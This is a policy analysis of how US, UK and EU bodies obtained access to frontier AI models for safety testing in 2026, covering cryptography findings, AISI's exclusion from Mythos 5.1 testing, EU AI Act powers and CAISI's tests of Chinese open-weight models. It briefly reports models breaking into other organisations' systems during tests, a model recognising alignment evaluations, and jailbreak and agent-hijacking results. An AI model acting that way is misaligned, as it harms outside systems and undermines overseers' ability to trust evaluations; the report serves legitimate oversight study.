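While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The test results were themselves sensitive, and the researchers told the government. On 2 December 2026, the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The agency urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

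The next day, The New York Times, citing unnamed people, reported that the NSA had asked both companies weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) summarises the story in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* and relays a Financial Times report that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the standard that protects most websites and online banking.

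VandeHei, also without naming sources, confirms that the administration asked for a pause and adds that it is unclear whether every company complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. On 8 December the NSA said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That could be true even if it had asked for a pause on one subject. The agency instead emphasized its cooperation with AI labs against foreign intelligence services, which it said were "actively targeting" AI companies (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

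Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, does not mention a request to pause. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that it came out alongside statements from the administration, after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. But they defended the testing as a way to learn what a model can do before release and to give defenders time.

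They cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who had joined the debate a day earlier. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes coordination with security agencies and thinks researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully. But she opposes slowing the research, because people trust a cipher after many experts have tried and failed to break it, and because a mathematical discovery will not stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers held this view long before AI could contribute to the research.

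Her argument is strongest if Chinese researchers would find the same weakness within months, because a pause would then mainly take time away from defenders. If the American models are well ahead, a pause could delay the attack for everyone, and the main danger becomes the theft that officials feared. The public evidence does not show which is true. OpenAI seems to have taken both sides seriously. Faisal writes that its chief research officer had told staff in mid-November to stop using its AI on problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough might "melt the internet".

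Evaluators cannot fully measure whether a model can break a cipher in use without risking a working attack on it. Pausing the research would also pause part of the safety testing, and if a small team did the work with the NSA, private and foreign evaluators could not check the result. Evaluators could instead test a model on invented ciphers, or on old ones that nobody relies on, and report only how many it broke. This test would be safe to share with AISI or METR. A high score would be a clear warning, but a low one would be weaker evidence, because real ciphers may have kinds of weaknesses that the test's designers did not think to include.

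## The UK institute left out of testing Mythos 5.1

The US review let American officials examine new models early, but the published order left open when allies could do the same. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations without letting AISI test it first. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until US officials had checked them. The administration dropped the request in October, and AISI tested the next Mythos model before its release.

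### How AISI gets access

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set up AISI in November 2023 and that it is now part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, but developers still have reasons to cooperate. Its staff may find holes in their safeguards before criminals do, and a good result from a government tester is more convincing than one from the developer itself.

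AISI's access has sometimes gone well beyond a customer's. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) recounts what Anthropic said in September 2025 it had given government researchers: models at several stages of development, in versions that customers could not get, and internal security information. The researchers also worked with early safeguards and with data from the classifiers, which flag harmful requests, while looking for ways round these protections. Their findings led Anthropic to change its defences. When AISI tested Mythos 5 in July 2026, it had a version without the hacking filters that protect Fable 5.

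These accounts mention confidential information and unusual versions of the models, but not activations or weights. On the three-level scale described earlier, AISI seems to have had generous black-box access, plus some of the background information that normally comes with deeper access.

AISI also works with CAISI. The British and American governments agreed in April 2024 to cooperate on testing, and their institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that year. Both tested Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. Two teams can catch each other's mistakes, but the partnership doesn't entitle AISI to every model that CAISI receives. AISI still needs the developer's agreement, and the events of September showed that it also needs the US government not to object.

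### The hacking tests of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated network, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In May, AISI tested a newer version. Shah reports that it completed the same attack, called The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second attack, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

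Unlike separate hacking puzzles, a long attack tests whether a model can keep going without a fatal mistake. Suppose a model has to get 32 independent steps right. If it manages each step 96% of the time, it will finish 27% of its attempts. At 98%, it will finish 52%. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often retry one, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability at each step can make success much more common.

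AISI also needed enough time to repeat the test. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 49% chance of failing twice in a row, so an evaluator with time for only two attempts could easily have concluded that Mythos Preview could not finish. With ten attempts, the chance of missing the ability falls to about 3%, but that is still too few attempts to measure progress precisely. Even if the April and May versions were equally good, the second would beat the first by this margin more than one time in ten. The completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

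Success on a simulated network does not prove that a model could take over a well-defended real one. But the April result gave outsiders evidence that did not come from Anthropic. The law firm CMS notes in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that sceptics would dismiss the company's claims about Mythos as publicity, and cites AISI's evaluation as a reason to take the claims seriously.

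### The release of Mythos 5.1

About a week after the launch of Mythos 5.1, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI the model beforehand, although comparable American organisations had received it. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. Its report relied on people familiar with the matter, who described concern within AISI and the British government. According to The Next Web's account of the report, officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies and saw Anthropic as falling into line with the Trump administration, though this was only a suspicion at that point.

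Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. It said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. This suggests the government had some say over who got the model, but the statement was about access in general and did not mention safety testing. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 through two programmes, one for defensive security work and one for the life sciences. Jones reports that Anthropic had developed the second with the US government.

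The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that AISI was still working closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week. The spokesperson added that the risks cross borders and "no country can tackle them alone".

AISI's test of Astra makes the exclusion harder to explain. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1 came out, and classified its hacking ability as "critical". If Mythos 5.1 was too dangerous to show a foreign government, it is odd that AISI was given access to Astra. Ticong also points out that Anthropic had let AISI test Mythos 5 despite restricting that model to selected American organisations. But that test took place in July, after Mythos 5's release and after the Commerce Department had lifted export controls on the model, so it is not an example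 of early access.

Another possible explanation, unrelated to politics, is a pause in hacking tests. When Mythos 5.1 came out, AISI's riskiest hacking tests were on hold after the July incident, and Anthropic had also paused some outside hacking evaluations. But AISI could have tested the model's behaviour or safeguards without running dangerous hacking tests, and it was able to test Astra. No one involved is reported to have given the pause as the reason.

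AISI could still use Fable 5.1, the public version released the same day, but Fable's filters kept AISI from measuring the model's full hacking ability. Anthropic's simulations suggest that Mythos 5.1 is much less likely than Mythos 5 to take severely harmful actions, but AISI lost the chance to check this before the launch. AISI was well placed to judge because it had seen Mythos 5 misbehave in its own tests.

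### The White House's request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House.

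The American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared their models with partners. The official also gave a simpler reason, "because they're American companies", and said the administration had followed this policy for every new frontier model.

Two days before the Politico report, Anthropic had released Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats the Opus 5.5 release as the second time in a month that Anthropic had left AISI out, though neither company had confirmed this. AISI could still use the public models as any customer could. But it had apparently lost the chance to test them before launch, when a developer can still change the safeguards, and perhaps access to special versions that customers never get.

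The official's account suggests that the policy was already in place when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, states that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. This is the most likely explanation, but neither Anthropic nor a named American official is reported to have confirmed it. The test of Astra does not rule it out, because US officials may have finished checking that model before AISI began, or may have applied the policy unevenly.

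| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch | The Financial Times report; AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged the lack of access, according to Stan | Strong |
| Comparable American organisations got it | The Financial Times report, consistent with Anthropic's announcement | Fairly strong |
| The White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them | Two unnamed sources in Politico, and a British official who confirmed the story | Strong |
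| The request was why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 | The American official's description of the policy, and Butcher's account | Plausible but unconfirmed |

Butcher calls the instruction an order, but the other reports describe a request, and none mentions a licence requirement like the one in June. Anthropic still had good reason to comply, because the Commerce Department could reimpose the June controls.

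The security reason for the request is stronger for sharing Mythos with foreign companies than for AISI's testing. A foreign company's employees could use the model to look for flaws in American software, so there is a case for letting American organisations repair their systems first. AISI's tests on invented networks carry less of that risk, although a user with the filters off could also use the model on real software. The administration could have dealt with that risk by limiting AISI to agreed tests on the developer's machines.

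Stopping AISI's access would also do little to prevent theft if the developers are vulnerable. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not prevent an adversarial country from stealing their models. Every additional user adds some risk, but a spy who wanted the weights would probably do better to attack the company that holds them.

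### How AISI regained access

On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The Straits Times reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the change.

Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its pre-release access to models. He said Britain had worked closely with the United States to achieve this, and credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Stan (2026) reports these remarks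 in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

Anthropic had not ended its relationship with AISI, even if it had withheld a new model for a time. The two had kept working together on older models, and on 23 October they published separate investigations of Mythos 5's behaviour in the July test. Anthropic described AISI's report as independent.

AISI then tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before the model's release on 9 November, and found that it almost always considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation. To learn this, AISI must have seen some of the model's reasoning, probably in its chain of thought. The table of contents in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) indicates that METR also assessed the model's capabilities and that Anthropic's system card discusses METR's report.

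News reports on the October reversal do not give the terms of AISI's renewed access, such as how long it may test a model or whether it can see a model's internals. If AISI received Mythos 5.2 only after Narayan's announcement, it had at most 20 working days before the launch, which would just meet the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for their shallowest level of access. AISI may have received the model earlier, or only days before the launch.

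It is also unclear whether American officials still run their checks first. According to Stan, the reversal undid a move that had put White House checks first, which suggests that they no longer do. But the unpublished US framework may still restrict sharing with foreign governments. Even if AISI can test before release, as agreed, it may have to wait until American officials have finished.

None of these accounts includes an explanation from Anthropic. The company gave none when the Financial Times story appeared and declined to comment to Politico. Neither Anthropic nor the administration immediately responded when Reuters asked about the reversal in October. The closest thing to an explanation is what the unnamed American official told Politico.

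### Competing readings of the exclusion

Later reports suggest that the White House was behind AISI's exclusion, although some British officials thought in September that American companies were becoming protectionist. OpenAI had shared Astra with AISI, and Anthropic shared Mythos 5.2 once the administration had dropped its request. Anthropic may still have been happy to comply with that request, since AISI had embarrassed it in August. But the pattern fits a company following its government's wishes better than one that wanted to keep foreigners out.

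The Next Web said that leaving AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1 might have been a single decision rather than a policy, and suggested judging by Anthropic's next launch. AISI reportedly did not get that next model, Opus 5.5, either, and the White House's request covered new models from two companies. The exclusion was therefore part of a policy, which the administration abandoned within weeks of it becoming public.

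Keegan McBride, who directs science, technology and AI policy at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, thought the exclusion was "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of safety institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

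The official's remark about American companies supports the first part of this account, but there is less evidence for the second. AISI cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model, and the official did not complain about foreign governance. American officials might still dislike a foreign body whose findings could embarrass their companies or lead other countries to regulate them. McBride's forecast covers two years, so the return of access does not refute it, and Narayan's caution suggests that he takes the same danger seriously.

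Preston Byrne, a lawyer commenting from the American side, blamed the institute's exclusion on Britain's regulation of online speech and suggested that the country might get software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship". Nothing in the official's explanation supports this, and the reports of the reversal mention no British concession on speech.

Miles Brundage, the lead author of the auditing paper discussed earlier and a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more concerned about lost testing. Brundage called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, the request kept new models from the stronger institute in the weeks when its findings could have been most useful. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had argued in July that restricting foreign safety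 institutes weakens the shared evidence countries would need in a crisis caused by AI.

AISI's work on Mythos 5.2 supports Brundage's view that AISI's access is worth having. A second government institute also matters more if the first becomes less independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This does not show that anyone changed a test result. But if the White House both decides when a model can be released and directs the people who test it, outsiders will have more reason to want AISI's opinion. AISI is not fully independent either, because it relies on developers for continued access to models.

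Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on voluntary access "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Later events mostly support the first claim. AISI got its access back because a minister persuaded the American government to change its mind, and AISI could have done nothing if he had failed. But voluntary access had produced useful work, including the April hacking results and changes to Anthropic's safeguards.

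The case for a mandatory British test is less clear, at least for a model like Mythos 5.1. A law could require Anthropic to submit a model before offering it in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. If the Commerce Department had reimposed its June controls, Anthropic would also have needed an American licence to give AISI the model. It could then have obeyed both governments by keeping the model out of Britain, and AISI would still have been unable to test it.

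## The European Union's legal power to demand access

Unlike Britain, the European Union has a law that can force a developer to let officials test a model. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives this power to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which acts through its AI Office. The power applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026, but by early December it was not known to have tested any models this way.

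### The powers in the AI Act

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask developers for the documents they must keep under the Act and for anything else it needs to check their compliance (SpringLex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024).

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Office can do this to check compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a formal alert from the Commission's scientific panel of independent experts. The Act uses "systemic risks" to mean large-scale harms such as chemical attacks or loss of control over a model. In either case, the Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means and appoint outside experts to run the tests.

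A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028 but did not change this power. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes.

A developer that refuses access, or gives misleading answers to a request for information, risks a fine of up to €15 million, or up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover is above €500 million. The Commission can also order the developer to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability in the EU or recall it (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

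The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission probably cannot demand access to most unreleased models.

### How deep the access can go

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out what the European Commission may ask for, including source code, weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for everything the developer's own employees have. This access is at least as deep as AL3, the deepest of the three access levels described earlier.

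The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission has to specify what it wants and by when. The regulation does not settle whether "access to model weights" means getting a copy or examining them on the developer's machines. A developer could reasonably argue that examining them on its machines is enough, since most known tests do not require a copy.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of what the testers do. This would address evaluators' complaint that a company can watch their tests. But those logs also help a developer detect theft, or a model that has started attacking outsiders, so the Commission would need good monitoring of its own.

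### The Code of Practice and "appropriate" access

Developers, rather than the Commission, will probably choose the evaluators for most outside testing under EU rules. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories agree to have models with systemic risk tested by qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator.

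After release, signatories also agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. This would improve access for evaluators who currently have only what customers get, although the Code doesn't specify how many evaluators are enough.

It is similarly loose about the "appropriate" access, information and time that evaluators should get. It says only that what is appropriate may follow best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues match these three phrases to their access levels:

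| Phrase in the Code | Level | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | AL1 (black-box) | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| State of the art | AL2 (grey-box) | A significant jump in ability |
| More innovative processes | AL3 (white-box) | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The researchers' proposal does not bind the AI Office, but it would help an evaluator negotiating with a company, because even AL1 includes 20 business days of access and a version of the model without refusal training. Without an agreed definition of "appropriate", a company can call five days of prompting appropriate, and the AI Office would have to show otherwise. About 40 specialists discussed the question in Brussels in May, and RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that there was still no shared definition.

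### ENISA's wait for Mythos

The EU first asked Anthropic for voluntary access to its model Mythos. On 11 May 2026 the Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to GPT-5.5 and said it would like something similar from Anthropic, which had not agreed, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). Anthropic had also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers took effect in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

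Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May, and Bloomberg reported on 2 June that ENISA would get access to the model. The EU first had to set up a secure way to use it, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides were still discussing terms when the US Commerce Department issued its order on 12 June.

ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was 100 days after Bloomberg's report. The American controls were in force for only 18 of those days, so they cannot explain most of the delay. The security arrangements may explain more of it, but neither side has said how long they took.

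The Next Web noted that Anthropic had by then released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had access to OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, and before that to GPT-5.6-Cyber. The reports do not specify whether ENISA could see any model's internals, and they include no test results.

The Commission may have had the legal power to demand access to much the same model as Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it was arguably not on the EU market. But Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the public form of the same model, on the same day. If Anthropic offered Fable 5.1 in the EU, the Commission could have demanded a version with the filters off, though it is not reported to have tried.

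### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. KIberblick reports that the requests went to more than 30 developers, mainly ones not already in informal contact with the office.

OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on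 loss-of-control incidents, but there are no reports that it issued the formal alert that could prompt an evaluation.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So the AI Office had not used Article 92 on either company's models, and there is no public sign that it had used the power on any other company's.

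Both incidents happened during testing, and legal experts doubt that the Act covers them, because it has a research exemption. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission could instead treat them as failures to assess risk during internal research. If the legal experts are right, the EU will have little power over models that may already be dangerous but are not yet on sale.

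The AI Office may also lack the staff for a demanding evaluation. In June, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The European Commission (2026) expects a new EU evaluation capacity, which will cover cybersecurity, to start work in 2027.

Outside experts could fill the gap, but the regulation requires the Commission to consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This counts against evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which learned much of what they know by working with developers, but it does not automatically exclude them.

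### When Brussels demands what Washington forbids

The table shows what each law would have required of Anthropic if the AI Office had wanted to test Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026.

| Dates | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| 9–11 June | No licence needed | The Commission could ask, but could not yet punish a refusal |
| 12–25 June | Licence needed for both models | The same |
| 26–29 June | Licence needed for Fable 5, and for Mythos 5 unless the tester was on the approved list | The same |
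| 30 June–1 August | No licence needed | The same |
| From 2 August | No licence needed, unless the Commerce Department reimposed its controls | Anthropic had to comply with a formal demand or risk a fine |

The American controls ended 33 days before the European Union's power to demand access began, so Anthropic could have obeyed both laws in June by refusing the AI Office access.

The same order in September could have put Anthropic in difficulty. Giving European officials access without a licence would have risked the criminal penalties that Lutnick threatened in June. Refusing would have risked an EU fine, which could reach $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. Anthropic could have applied for a licence and asked the Commission for more time, which the regulation allows if there are good reasons and the delay would not harm the investigation. The Commission can also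 choose not to impose a fine. If Washington had refused the licence, Anthropic would probably have withheld access, since most of its executives and computers are within reach of American prosecutors.

The Commission could avoid some of this conflict by appointing American experts to run the tests in the United States. The June order did not restrict American users, and the EU regulation sets no nationality requirement for experts. The experts could send back scores without giving any European access to the model. However, the Commission would then depend on experts whom the US government could stop, and a US official might still object to detailed findings leaving the country.

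A demand for a copy of the weights would be much harder to reconcile with American policy. The Commerce Department could require a licence for the copy by sending a single letter, as it did in June for foreign use of the models.

An informal American request, like the one that kept new models from AISI in September, has no legal force, so a company facing a formal EU demand could tell the White House that it had to comply. The company would still risk the Commerce Department responding with an order.

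### Why developers are wary of the AI Office

RUSI observes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. If AISI finds a flaw in a model's safeguards, the developer gets a chance to fix it, but the AI Office might use the same flaw as evidence that the developer had not assessed the risk properly. A developer's lawyers would therefore advise it to hand over only what the law requires, even though evaluations work best when engineers volunteer their concerns.

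This may be one reason Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to ENISA, which cannot fine the company under the AI Act. But ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, so a developer cannot be sure that ENISA's findings will stay within the agency.

The European Commission has tried to reassure companies by starting with informal talks. In an FAQ, it calls these "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice". The talks may encourage companies to be candid, though companies know that the same officials can later use their formal powers.

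Outside experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security measures throughout their appointment. The Act requires authorities to ask only for data they strictly need and to delete it once they no longer need it. A developer can object to an expert who lacks independence or the required expertise.

These protections are weaker on two points. The regulation calls for experts to have "appropriate security protocols" but doesn't define them, whereas the unenforced American rule of 2025 set detailed standards for storing model weights abroad. And if the Commission brings a case against one company, that company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file, including documents from its competitors. They must sign strict terms, and the Commission can withhold the most damaging material in exceptional cases. Even so, OpenAI might hesitate to supply details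 of its training methods that Anthropic's outside lawyers and experts could see in a later case against Anthropic.

### Whether the legal right has secured more than agreement

So far, voluntary agreement has produced more testing than the EU's legal power has. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview and examined Mythos 5.2 before release. ENISA also got access to Mythos 5 through negotiation, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The AI Office has received documents and answers but has not published an evaluation.

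The threat of compulsion may have helped ENISA get access. Anthropic made its offer within weeks of Regnier's warning, and ENISA's access was confirmed 39 days after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. But the offer came two months before the Commission could use those powers, and ENISA still did not get Mythos 5.1 after they took effect. The timing is therefore weak evidence that the law led to ENISA's access.

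The law has been more clearly useful for getting information. When the AI Office found the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate, it could demand better ones and fine a company that gave misleading answers, whereas AISI could only have asked again. The EU's right is also more durable than AISI's arrangement, which a White House request interrupted for several weeks, but that right would not overcome an American export ban. The AI Office probably still needs the developer's consent to test a model before release, as AISI does.

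## US testing of Chinese models whose weights are public

American officials can test many of the leading Chinese models in depth without a formal demand or the developer's cooperation, because the developers publish the weights. The EU's AI Office would need one or the other to test an American model in depth. In the summer of 2026, CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI never queried Z.ai's API, so Z.ai had no control over the tests and could not observe them.

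In principle anyone can test a model whose weights are public, but the hardware is expensive. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, one of the types CAISI uses. A government institute can rent that many, but a small evaluator might struggle to pay for more than a few weeks.

### A safety test and a measure of a rival

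The first evaluation published by CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, came out on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

DeepSeek's models did worse than the American models in the security tests. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to be hijacked, meaning that they followed instructions an attacker had planted to divert them from the user's task. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American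 models did.

CAISI does this work under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to publish evaluations of the most advanced Chinese models. CAISI must also assess how widely people use foreign AI, the state of international competition, and any security flaws or "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. Companies can therefore use the same test to judge whether a model is safe to use, and officials can use it to judge how far ahead America is. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick focused mostly on the US lead, announcing that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

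Making a model's weights public does not guarantee that test results will be published. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the Commerce Department then held back the findings for months, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department.

In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% when asked in English. Testing only in English would therefore have missed most of this agreement.

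### How CAISI estimated an eight-month gap

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using item response theory, a method developed for human exams. Each model gets an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

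*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the scores that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. The estimated gap is based on V4 Pro performing about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

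The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 varies widely by subject, which a single score does not show. V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but it solved an estimated 32% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. The eight-month average is therefore a poor guide to the gap in hacking, the area that most worries security officials.

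DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months, but CAISI's estimate is probably better, at least for unfamiliar tasks. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI fixed its list in advance and included two private sets of tasks, which are harder for a developer to train for. CAISI built one of these sets itself, so outsiders cannot check it. The other belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, and V4 Pro scored 46% on it, compared with 79% for GPT-5.5.

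### What the weights added to the tests

Most of CAISI's findings come from what the models wrote and did, so it could have made similar measurements through an API. Having the weights let CAISI choose the exact version to test, keep its questions from the developer and rule out hidden filters. It cautions that tests through the developers' own services might give different results, especially on safeguards. To check that it was running the models properly, CAISI reproduced some of the scores that DeepSeek and Z.ai published.

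Access to the weights was most useful for testing how a model behaves when people run it themselves. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step with no stated malicious purpose.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026 before publishing its weights, was harder to test. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later. They based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on a single benchmark, in which models try to exploit 41 flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses.

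Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on this benchmark, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name those models. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, which the best models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. It also attempted The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack that AISI had used to test Mythos Preview. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. This shows that it can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to establish how often it would. Moonshot has since released the weights, according to TechInformed.

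CAISI's published work makes little use of the deeper tests that public weights allow. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 reports no fine-tuning on hazardous material and no study of activations, and CAISI did not test a version with the refusal training removed. Evaluators of closed American models have been asking to run these tests. Because GLM-5.2's weights are public, CAISI needed only time, money and skill to run them.

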